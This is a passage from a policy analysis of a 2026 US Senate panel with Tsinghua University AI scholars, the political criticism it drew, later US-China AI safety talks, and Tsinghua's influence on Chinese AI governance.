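Two days before the panel, Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote that Tsinghua had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". He pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose founders had moved to Singapore, and had restricted the founders from leaving China during the review. In his view, China was protecting its best AI from Americans while Sanders offered Chinese officials a say in American policy. Fox News, which reported his comments, noted that Xue chairs a national committee backed by the science ministry and that Zeng also has ties to it. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security.

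The critics are right that Xue and Zeng hold government advisory posts. The posts matter because Xue was describing a system of regulation he had helped design, which gave him a reason to present it favorably. But Sanders disclosed the posts when he introduced Xue as the chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as a member. Listeners who know that a speaker advises a government can allow for bias, and such a speaker may also know more about what that government would accept.

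Tegmark and Krueger, who held no Chinese posts, made much the same argument about shared danger as Xue, so his posts do not make it wrong.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to taking lessons on AI ethics from China, which it called one of the world's worst abusers of human rights. It also complained that Sanders had not invited any advocates for democracy or privacy. The panel was less balanced without an advocate who could have asked Xue about censorship or surveillance, but that did not make cooperation against a dangerous model less useful.

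### Who should write the rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI. He saw more danger in letting another country set the global standard. Domino Theory also quotes him comparing the panel to asking Hugo Chávez, the former Venezuelan president, for economic advice.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down too. He told reporters that competition did not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because a president negotiates for his country while a panel mainly influences opinion. But it shows that meeting Chinese representatives is not in itself a concession.

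Tegmark argued that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before selling a product, as sandwich shops and drug companies do. The two Chinese speakers, Xue and Zeng, did not tell Americans how to regulate AI. The *Washington Post* editorial, headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", exaggerated when it described them as making "the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Xue listed the UN's work among efforts that were not effective enough, and Zeng mentioned that he had once briefed the Security Council.

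Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, makes a stronger version of the objection. She places the panel in a wider Chinese diplomatic effort to influence AI norms, which are still unsettled, and argues that countries that set standards can strengthen their lead in technology. The panel did give Xue a prominent place to present Chinese regulation as balanced, and I-AIIG then advertised a "rare alignment" between the two countries' scholars. This was useful publicity for China, but it was much less than setting a standard, and Americans would have more influence over shared standards if they helped to write them.

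### Whether restraint helps a competitor

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed broader rules. Joe Grogan, a former adviser to Trump, connected the bill with the panel in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington*. He argued that data centres support military planning, intelligence and cyber operations as well as chatbots, and that if the United States alone stops building them, China can catch up and then set the terms. Some Democrats shared this worry, and Senator Mark Warner had called the moratorium "idiocy".

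This is a strong objection to the bill, because China would be free to continue while American companies waited. But neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned the bill, and cooperation on safety does not require it. Grogan also cited a report that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. He did not say that the donors were Chinese or connect them with anyone on the panel.

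Jack Butler opposed collaborating with China on AI in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reproduces. Sanders had compared AI safety to nuclear arms control between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Butler replied that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements and complied only because of American strength. He saw no reason to trust China more, given its surveillance and repression of minorities.

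Tegmark had already given a partial answer on the panel. He said the two Cold War governments did not trust each other, but each knew the other did not want to die in a nuclear war. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing wants a superintelligence to overthrow it. Krueger added that the American government had not seriously tried to reach an agreement, so nobody could say China would refuse.

The disagreement depends largely on whether leaders believe the danger is real. A government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has good reason to stop, whatever its rival does. One that thinks it can control superintelligence may see a decisive advantage in building it first, and may promise to stop only to slow its rival down. Tegmark's argument therefore does not remove the need for verification, and Butler's justifies demanding verification but not refusing to talk.

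Some people concerned about AI risk took a position between the two. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to reach conservative audiences, told Axios that the United States should talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

### The security case against Tsinghua

In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article on a conservative news site, Stoll wrote that Tsinghua "works hand in hand with the Chinese government and military". Stoll linked the university to hacking in 2018, when Chinese attackers targeted organisations in Alaska around the time of the state's trade talks with China. Stoll does not name anyone at Tsinghua who took part. Attackers can use a large university's network without its knowledge, so the episode is weak evidence against the university's leaders and almost no evidence about Xue.

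Stoll also names the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation among the main employers of the university's engineers, but where some graduates work doesn't show what Tsinghua's laboratories do for the military.

American trade restrictions affect at least one of the university's partners. The Beijing Academy of AI, which signed a contract with AIR when the institute opened, has been on the Entity List since March 2025.

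Such ties matter more for joint technical work than for public discussion. Xue studies public policy, and he gave away no technical secrets in a livestreamed conversation. Joint testing of frontier models would be riskier because the results could also help a military. If the two governments ever create Xue's safe zones, they will have to decide which laboratories may take part and what data those laboratories may see. Xue's critics could reasonably ask for those rules before any joint technical work begins.

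### What followed in May

The plan to put AI on the agenda for the Trump-Xi summit predated the panel. Sanders said during the discussion that he had read about it in a newspaper the week before. On 11 May, in his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he cited the scientists' warnings and asked the two presidents to let experts share technical information and develop red lines, to make sure that AI models are safe, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

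The presidents agreed only to start official talks. Bessent, who had attacked the panel two weeks earlier, announced in Beijing that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the protocol would cover best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". Bessent did not want it to stifle innovation.

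This was only a partial reversal. Bessent said the talks were possible because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He had objected to Chinese influence over American rules, and he still wanted the United States to stay ahead. But he now accepted, as Sanders and Xue had argued, that the two countries could discuss AI safety while competing, so Butler's "No" was no longer the administration's policy.

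Many in Congress remained hostile. In June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Jim Banks's Senate office. At the time of the panel, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger. In September, however, Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led a group of House Democrats in calling for AI diplomacy with China, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

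## How much the Tsinghua scholars influence Chinese policy

The Tsinghua scholars have well-documented access to the Chinese government, and Xue Lan has helped write official texts on AI. He chairs the national committee that issued principles for AI in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, and China's foreign ministry later published a text with many of the same phrases. It is much less certain that he or his colleagues have changed the decisions of China's leaders. No public record shows a leader adopting a policy on their advice, and analysts who credit them with influence mostly infer it from similar wording.

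### The national expert committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Xue was the only Tsinghua member among the original seven. The others included Zeng Yi; Gao Qiqi, who later co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper with Xue; and Zhou Bowen, who then worked for the online retailer JD.com and now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

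In June 2019 the committee issued eight principles for "responsible AI", including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and international cooperation. The committee wanted AI systems to be safe and controllable, and asked for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI. This was four years before the first IDAIS meeting, so Xue's interest in future risks predates the Western campaigns of 2023.

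The September 2021 ethical norms are more detailed, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Under the norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with an AI system and shut it down at any time. The committee also told readers not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks.

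### What the committee can decide

The committee is an advisory body that can recommend policies and draft principles, but it cannot pass laws, fine companies or stop the release of a model. CSET points out that the 2021 norms do not specify an enforcement mechanism or mention penalties.

Principles can still affect companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. Xue said in 2020 that more AI companies had written internal policies based on the 2019 principles, but that companies needed to do more, especially on privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). This is the chair's assessment of his committee's work, and a company can write a policy without changing its products.

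The committee's 2021 norms had official backing, since the science ministry published them, but binding rules have a different basis. Foreign observers often treat the committee's texts as government policy. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy at the German think tank MERICS, called the norms the first specification on AI ethics from the Chinese government, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates draft rules on the ethical management of AI, which cite a national law on scientific progress and two earlier official documents on the ethics of science and technology. The draft rules do not name the committee's norms, although the drafters may have used some of the ideas.

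### Xue's access to the cabinet and the Politburo

Schwarzman College lists Xue as a counsellor of the State Council, a post in which he advises the cabinet but does not vote. There is no public record of which of his suggestions on AI, if any, the cabinet has adopted.

He also belongs to a strategic advisory committee that helps the government carry out its 2017 AI development plan. One member described the committee's job as giving professional guidance, particularly on the AI industry, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. CSET found Chinese media reports of only two events that the whole committee had attended, in 2017 and 2019. Committee members may also advise officials individually.

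Xue lectured the Politburo on emergency management on 29 November 2019, according to the Tsinghua SDG Institute, which he co-directs. The newsletter ChinaTalk counts this as the latest of three such lectures he has given. Few academics have such access, but he gained it as a specialist in public policy and crisis management. None of the evidence shows that he has lectured the Politburo on AI.

### Xi's letter to Yao

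Andrew Yao's best-known link to the leadership is a letter from Xi Jinping in June 2024, twenty years after Yao joined Tsinghua. Yao had written to Xi about his teaching and research. In his reply, Xi praised Yao's work and said he hoped Yao would find new ways to train talented people and help China become more self-reliant in science and technology. Xinhua's official report, *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), does not mention AI safety.

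ChinaTalk cites the letter as one reason to think that Xi favours AI experts who worry about risk. The letter is better evidence that Xi values Yao as a teacher, since Xi could admire the Yao Class without sharing its founder's worries about AI.

Xi's letter praising Yao may have made it easier for Yao to speak freely about catastrophic risk. About three weeks later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

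### Tracing the words from 2018 to 2023

The best evidence that the committee influenced official language is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023. The table compares the committee's texts with the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

| Subject | Expert committee | Initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where bias can enter | "data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, product R&D, and application" (2019) | "data collection, algorithm design, technology development, and product development and application" |
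| Abuse of personal data | "theft, tampering, disclosure, or other illegal collection or use" (2019) | "theft, tampering, leaking, and other illegal collection and use" |
| Oversight | "auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness" (2019) | "trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced" |
| Style of regulation | "Agile governance" (2019) | "implement agile governance" |
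| Human control | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (2021) | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

Some of the differences come from translation. In the Chinese text of the principles by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019), the word that New America translates as "disclosure" also means "leaking", and the word translated as "auditability" can equally mean that someone can review a system.

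The people who drafted the initiative almost certainly used the committee's texts or a shared source, because the initiative and those texts list the same stages of development, in the same order, in a passage about bias. The passages on human control are weaker evidence, since two groups of officials might have written about that independently. The drafters cannot have taken these phrases from the first IDAIS statement, because the ministry's page is dated 20 October 2023, the last day of the Ditchley Park meeting.

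The drafters dropped the right to shut down an AI system at any time, which would have given people a practical means of control. The initiative is a diplomatic proposal to other countries and imposes no new duties on Chinese companies. The committee therefore influenced what China says abroad, and Xue shares the credit with six colleagues from other institutions.

Some of the language also came from the leadership. In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo that China must ensure AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). He also asked for more research on the legal, ethical and social issues AI raises. The science ministry set up the committee less than five months later, and the committee repeated his three adjectives in the introduction to its principles. In 2019, Fu Ying led work on another set of principles, which also included the idea that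 AI should be safe and controllable.

The sequence suggests that Xi set the general aim, the scholars worked out what it might involve, and diplomats then used some of their wording. An expert may have influenced even Xi's words, since Gao Wen of Peking University had just lectured the Politburo on AI.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Official media reported that Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has one paragraph on these risks. Most of the rest is about chips, software, industry and training, and the headline's emphasis is on self-reliance and applications.

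Specialists disagreed about how much this owed to the safety scholars. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued that CnAISDA was gaining meaningful influence. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought Xi was giving existing priorities more emphasis, though they accepted that "unprecedented" was new for the leadership and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual.

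#### Early warning

ChinaTalk likened the call for early warning to the document CnAISDA had presented in Paris ten weeks before the session, which proposed warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. Given the dates, the document could have influenced the call, but preparation for a study session can take three months or more, so officials may have been working on this one before the Paris launch.

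Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in two other possible sources, the committee's 2021 norms and China's revised national emergency response plan of February 2025. The norms would be a link to Xue, while the emergency plan would suggest that officials had applied their usual method for disasters to AI. Xue has studied emergency management for years, so he could have influenced that method too, but this is speculation.

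#### Public goods

Singer's other example is weaker. He thought Xi had borrowed the idea of AI as a "global public good" from statements such as the one IDAIS issued in Venice. Xue had also led a 2024 report that described AI safety in those terms. ChinaTalk found some influence plausible but noted that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI rather than protection from its dangers. Xi also used the Chinese word for "international" instead of "global". A country can share AI with its partners as an international public good without making the technology safer.

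#### The lecturer from Xi'an

Tsinghua may be the main contact for foreigners, but China's leaders have many other experts to choose from. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the 2025 session. Gao, who gave the 2018 lecture, was not from Tsinghua either. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates an address on AI that Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave to the standing committee of China's legislature.

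Zheng may still have told the leaders about loss of control. Three months after his selection, according to Concordia AI, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public comments by him on frontier risks. If he made the same point to the Politburo, the leaders heard from him a concern that foreigners associate with Yao and Xue.

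ChinaTalk reports that party officials choose the expert who gives a lecture and help prepare the text to suit the leader's priorities, with up to three rehearsals. The sessions usually spread views that the leader already holds. A lecture, including Xue's in 2019, is therefore not proof of influence.

### Loss of control in the 2026 speeches

In 2026, China's leaders spoke more openly about losing control of AI. In June, Premier Li Qiang said the risks of "technological runaway and ethical lapses" had become more pronounced, according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026). In July, Xi called for efforts to "forestall loss of control". The English transcript of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), also includes the phrase "always under human control" from the committee's 2021 norms.

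The phrase is weaker evidence of the scholars' influence in 2026 than in 2023, because by then it had become standard in Chinese policy. Li Qiang said in Shanghai in 2025 that people should always control AI. A 2026 guideline on AI ethics states that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans", according to China Daily. Officials could now mention human control without consulting a scholar or an old committee text.

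"Loss of control" is more specific. Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July speech that it contained Xi's first known mention of this risk specifically about AI. He had raised it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. But she was not sure he meant AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's leading theoretical journal used a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement.

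Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered another explanation in the same collection. She argued that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models were behind. As the models approached the frontier, she said, the danger became more relevant within China, and the country had to take foreign concerns seriously to be a credible leader. Her examples of those concerns included the 2025 red lines call, which Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed. The scholars could have helped officials understand the problem, but better Chinese models would have made it more urgent even without them.

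### Growth comes first

Xi began his proposals in July with innovation and industry, then turned to risk. He wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, similarly begins with China's models, patents, chips and factories, and discusses safety rules later.

The leadership still pays some attention to risk. Chen and Gu report that the State Council included monitoring, early warning and emergency response in its "AI Plus" guidelines. Xi's words of April 2025 thus became part of a government programme, though its main purpose is to spread the use of AI across the economy.

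Regulation has followed a similar pattern. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese regulators relaxed their draft rules on generative AI before issuing the final version in July 2023, when the party wanted to revive growth after the pandemic. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the party set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, which could lead to stricter rules. The published decision mentioned the system alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. A senior official in Jiangsu province then called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". Some officials outside the Tsinghua group were therefore using the language of frontier safety, but ChinaTalk still saw no substantial result from the plenum's goal after the April 2025 session.

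New restrictions would be stronger evidence that safety concerns affect decisions, but they would not necessarily show that Tsinghua has influence. After Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and tighter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. Arcesati noted media reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open models, but could not tell whether officials were worried about dangerous systems or about losing technology to competitors. The Tsinghua scholars have also called for testing, but the government could restrict models simply to protect its technology.

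### Xue as independent expert and state adviser

Xue's interview with the *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate his own views from the official position. In Pekingnology's translation, he says that people must keep "ultimate control" over AI. He says concern is growing that frontier models may already be in a dangerous phase, and that more people in the industry are asking whether it is time to pause. His main example, which he calls "a stage that must be avoided", is an AI system that keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody knows how capable it might become.

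In the same interview he says that no other country is as proactive as China in guiding AI, and that the Communist Party keeps adapting to change. He does not identify any Chinese company that takes too many risks or any gap in Chinese rules. He says society cannot let the companies developing large models decide where they lead, but this criticism could apply to companies anywhere.

Xue commends China for introducing laws quickly "when a problem emerges", which does not fit very well with his warning. That approach may work for fake videos or unsafe chatbots, but it would be a poor plan for a system that escapes human control, because there might be no chance to write a better law afterwards. Xue seems to recognise this, since he also says advance preparation is essential, but he does not say whether China is prepared.

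Xue probably believes both parts. He had been signing warnings about loss of control since 2024, so he did not adopt the concern because Xi mentioned it. As an adviser, he has reason to think good advice can influence Chinese policy. But the interview appeared about two weeks after Xi's speech, when loss of control had become a safe subject for a party newspaper, so it does not show that Xue put the subject on Xi's agenda.

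His emphasis also depends on the audience. He gave his speech comparing language models to early car engines at a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy. In Pekingnology's translation, he calls for people to keep final authority over decisions but doesn't mention the danger of AI improving itself. He said better institutions for using AI would give China a foundation for shaping the technology instead of following others.

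The interview is most informative where Xue goes further than Xi did. Xi spoke in general terms about preventing loss of control, whereas Xue described a way it could happen and raised the question of a pause. But when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer and instead explained the danger of self-improving AI again.

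## Why Tsinghua became the main academic contact

Tsinghua's position depends mainly on a small group of well-known people with complementary skills, and on foreign organisers who met them early and keep inviting them. The university's American origins and its links to AI companies matter less. Other Chinese institutions test AI models more or have seats at the United Nations that Tsinghua lacks, and those in Shanghai are becoming more important.

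### The six cases compared

| Case | Who invited whom | Tsinghua figures | Their capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Yao and Zhang founded it with Bengio and Russell, and the organisers invite the rest | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu | Founders and individual signatories | Five joint statements |
| Reports and statements | Foreign researchers and non-profits sought advisers, co-authors and signatories | Yao, Zhang, Xue | Advisers, co-authors, signatories | A scientific report, joint papers, public appeals |
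| CnAISDA | Chinese institutions formed it and invited foreigners to its events | Yao, Xue, Fu | Founders and advocates | A network without its own testers |
| United Nations | I-AIIG invited UN agencies and speakers | Xue, Liang Zheng | Organisers and partners | Forums and a research hub |
| Security talks | Brookings approached Fu | Fu, Xiao Qian | Members of an unofficial delegation | A glossary and a shared view on nuclear decisions |
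| Capitol Hill | Senator Sanders invited Xue | Xue | Academic who advises the state | A public discussion, no joint text |

Xue took part in five of the six cases, Yao and Fu in three each, and Zhang in two. None of them could commit the Chinese government to anything. CnAISDA comes closest to an official role, because its founders say it represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes.

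Both foreigners and Tsinghua scholars initiated contact. Brookings and Sanders approached Tsinghua, while Yao and Zhang helped to found IDAIS, and I-AIIG started its own forum in 2020.

The most detailed agreements came from IDAIS and the security talks, where many of the same people met repeatedly. Xue and the other speakers on the Capitol Hill panel met once. Repeated meetings probably help, although both dialogues, unlike the panel, also set out to produce something in writing.

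### American origins and foreign ties

After foreign armies put down the Boxer Uprising in 1900, China had to pay compensation to the countries involved. The United States later returned part of its share to educate Chinese students in America. This money funded the school that became Tsinghua, which opened in 1911 to prepare those students. Singer and colleagues argue that these American beginnings, and the partnerships that followed, help explain why Tsinghua is so important in China's discussion of AI policy.

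Tsinghua's American origins in 1911 are only loosely connected to its role in AI dialogues in 2023. The university lost most of its American contacts for about three decades after the Communist victory in 1949. Peking University also has American roots, since its campus once belonged to Yenching University, which American missionaries founded, but it is much less prominent in the AI dialogues.

Tsinghua's present ties matter more. Schwarzman College, which the American financier Stephen Schwarzman helped fund, brings mostly foreign students to the campus. It also gives Xue, its dean, a title that foreigners recognise. Xue also chairs a Chinese government committee, but inviting him as dean of an international college looks less political than inviting him as the committee's chair.

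Tsinghua's business school has had an advisory board of international executives, deans and scholars since October 2000. On 13 October 2026, board members including the chairman, Tim Cook of Apple, met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. They talked mainly about how to develop and govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ding welcomed their support for WAICO, the new AI organisation in Shanghai.

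Few universities can bring foreign company heads to a leader of that rank. But Xinhua mentions only "common security" and no particular danger from AI, and the executives spoke of their commitment to the Chinese market. None of the six cases appears to have grown out of the board. The meeting is better evidence that Chinese leaders are used to meeting influential foreigners through Tsinghua.

### Careers abroad

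Yao, who comes from Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and worked at several American universities, including Princeton, before he joined Tsinghua, according to Jin's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025). Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, which is now one of I-AIIG's partners. Zhang worked for Microsoft before he became president of Baidu, and Fu spent years in Chinese embassies.

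These careers gave them foreign acquaintances and practice in working with people from other countries, and made language less of a barrier. Guest and colleagues note that some AI safety terms have different nuances in Chinese and English, and that waiting for a translator makes conversation harder. They suggest that organisers could give some preference to people with particularly fluent English, but warn that this may exclude others who have much to contribute.

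But foreign experience is common among leading Chinese AI researchers. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, as Xue does, but signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. A career abroad makes it easier to join a dialogue, but a person must also be worried enough about AI to make time for the dialogue.

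Tsinghua had an advantage because it had recruited Yao, Fu, Xue and Zhang, and by the end of 2020 each of them led an institute there. When foreign interest in AI safety grew in 2023, they already had staff and a platform.

### Scientific standing and AI companies

Tsinghua's reputation in AI is very high. *Move over Harvard and MIT* (Fore, 2025) reported that it was ahead of the Ivy League universities in AI-related output. The university also attracts established scientists from abroad. In July 2026 Omar Yaghi, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, left Berkeley to lead a new Tsinghua institute for AI in chemistry and materials, according to The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026).

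Tsinghua's research reputation makes it easy to justify inviting its scholars, but most of that research is not about safety. Andrew Yao's standing probably matters more in the dialogues, because he is China's only Turing laureate and can sign a warning alongside Bengio and Hinton as their equal.

Tsinghua is also close to the companies that build Chinese models. In 2018 Beijing made it easier for university researchers to start businesses, and the next year Tang Jie spun Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, out of his Tsinghua laboratory. As a student, Yang had worked with Tang on machine learning. Two other former Tsinghua researchers, one of them from the Yao Class, started AI companies in Shanghai. A *Wall Street Journal* profile of Tang and Yang, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in 2026, put the value of Z.ai and Moonshot at tens of billions of dollars each.

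These ties could be useful because an agreement on testing or release achieves little unless developers accept it. Some company leaders have signed IDAIS statements. Zhipu's chief executive and Edward Tian signed the one in Beijing, and Tang signed the one in Venice. Tian chairs AsiaInfo, one of the companies that signed contracts with AIR on its opening day.

The lists that IDAIS published for its first four meetings include nobody from Moonshot or DeepSeek, even though Moonshot's founder has a link to Tsinghua. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in Hangzhou and ran a hedge fund before he turned to language models, so Tsinghua has less of a connection to him, though he and Tang have spoken.

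Business ties can also make scholars less cautious. In July 2026, ten months after Tang signed the call for red lines, he told Z.ai's staff in a memo that whoever pushed the technological limit "even an inch higher" would redefine what was possible in every industry. To Vima reports that his team wanted its next model to carry out research tasks lasting weeks. Anthropic has accused both Z.ai and Moonshot of breaking its rules through large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Neither company has commented. American developers may therefore trust Tsinghua's company founders less, even when they trust Yao.

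### Science, policy and diplomacy on one campus

Singer and colleagues think Tsinghua became central to CnAISDA because it has both technical expertise and political influence. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to officials, and Tsinghua's technical experts work alongside people who know the government.

Tsinghua had three kinds of expertise that were useful in IDAIS and CnAISDA, and most universities would have lacked at least one of them. Yao could explain what an advanced AI system might do, Xue how a government might regulate it, and Fu how to present the idea to foreign officials.

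Having different kinds of experts on one campus mattered less in the other cases, where foreigners mostly needed one kind. Bengio's report had computer scientists as senior advisers, and Sanders wanted someone who could explain Chinese policy. In the security talks, the Chinese team drew too little on the rest of the university. Sun Chenghao of CISS complained that unofficial talks on AI had too few scientists, although IIIS and AIR are also at Tsinghua.

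### Invitations to familiar people

Organisers of a recurring dialogue must decide how many participants to replace each time. In their guide, Guest and colleagues explain that inviting new people creates more relationships, while returning participants form stronger ones and already know the rules. They also advise organisers to choose people with good connections to the groups they hope to influence. The Tsinghua group fits this advice well, and Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, now runs the organisation behind IDAIS.

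Tsinghua scholars provided most of the continuity among Chinese signatories as the organisers brought in new institutions. Fifteen people from Chinese organisations signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, counting Fu as part of Tsinghua. Seven of them had signed an earlier statement, and five of those seven were from Tsinghua. Only one of the eight new signatories, Xu Wei of IIIS, was from Tsinghua. Yao is the only person from a Chinese institution who certainly signed all five statements.

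Foreign organisers did not make these choices alone. As founders of the series, Yao and Zhang may have helped to choose their own colleagues.

Personal contacts also connect the cases. Bengio founded IDAIS with Yao and Zhang, who both later became senior advisers to his report. Max Tegmark signed the Shanghai statement with Xue nine months before they spoke on the same panel in Washington. It is not known who suggested Xue to Sanders, but Tegmark could have vouched for him.

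Chinese officials have often chosen experts from outside Tsinghua. China nominated Zeng Yi to the advisory panel for Bengio's report. None of the four Chinese members of the UN's two expert bodies on AI came from Tsinghua, and neither did the scientists who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and 2025. The science ministry did choose Xue to chair its expert committee, so the government doesn't object to Tsinghua in general. But its other choices suggest that foreign scientists and think tanks did more than the Chinese government to make the university the main contact.

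### Other institutions in Beijing

Foreigners could choose a partner other than Tsinghua for many purposes. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) surveyed possible counterparts to the AI safety institutes and recommended I-AIIG for international cooperation only. They judged that the Beijing Academy of AI also did relevant work on standards and on technical research and testing.

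#### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The academy has Zeng, who has briefed the UN Security Council and holds the official nominations that Yao and Zhang lack. He also has his own foreign partners. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report by about 40 experts that proposes a UN-centred way to manage frontier risks. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The two men also launched an international research network on AI governance, according to its founding statement, AIR Net (2025). The network has no connection with Tsinghua's AIR.

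Much of the academy's role in the dialogues depends on Zeng, whereas foreigners can contact a computer scientist, a policy scholar or a former diplomat at Tsinghua. Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements, but nobody from the academy signed the one in Shanghai.

#### Peking University

Peking University has a laboratory devoted to AI alignment. Its head, Yang Yaodong, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Peking University specialises more clearly in technical safety than IIIS, where safety is less central. But in these dialogues it has lacked a public policy scholar or former diplomat as visible as Xue or Fu.

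#### The Beijing Academy of AI

The Beijing Academy of AI receives money from the central and city governments and was one of China's leading developers of frontier models in 2023, according to Guest and colleagues, who saw no clear American equivalent. Singapore has worked with the academy on red-teaming, which is closer to practical safety work than most of Tsinghua's meetings are. The academy also holds a large annual conference.

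The academy's place on the American Entity List is a serious disadvantage. Three people from the academy signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing and two signed in Venice, but none signed in Shanghai, four months after the listing. The listing may have discouraged the organizers from inviting the academy's people, though the dialogue also had new hosts in a different city. Tsinghua is an easier partner for Americans who want to avoid questions about export controls, at least for policy discussions.

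### The Shanghai institutions

#### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory can build and test advanced models on a scale that Tsinghua's policy institutes cannot. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues for a "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve at the same pace as capability. In July 2025 he proposed a five-level scale for general AI, with safety standards for each level. A system at the fourth level would exceed 99 percent of human experts in many fields and would need to be able to examine its own development. According to Concordia AI, an official of China's economic planning agency praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

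A foreign safety institute that wants to compare test results would probably learn more from this laboratory than from I-AIIG. But nobody at the laboratory has Fu's diplomatic experience, and Zhou has been more cautious than Yao about signing statements and did not sign the Shanghai one.

#### Fudan University

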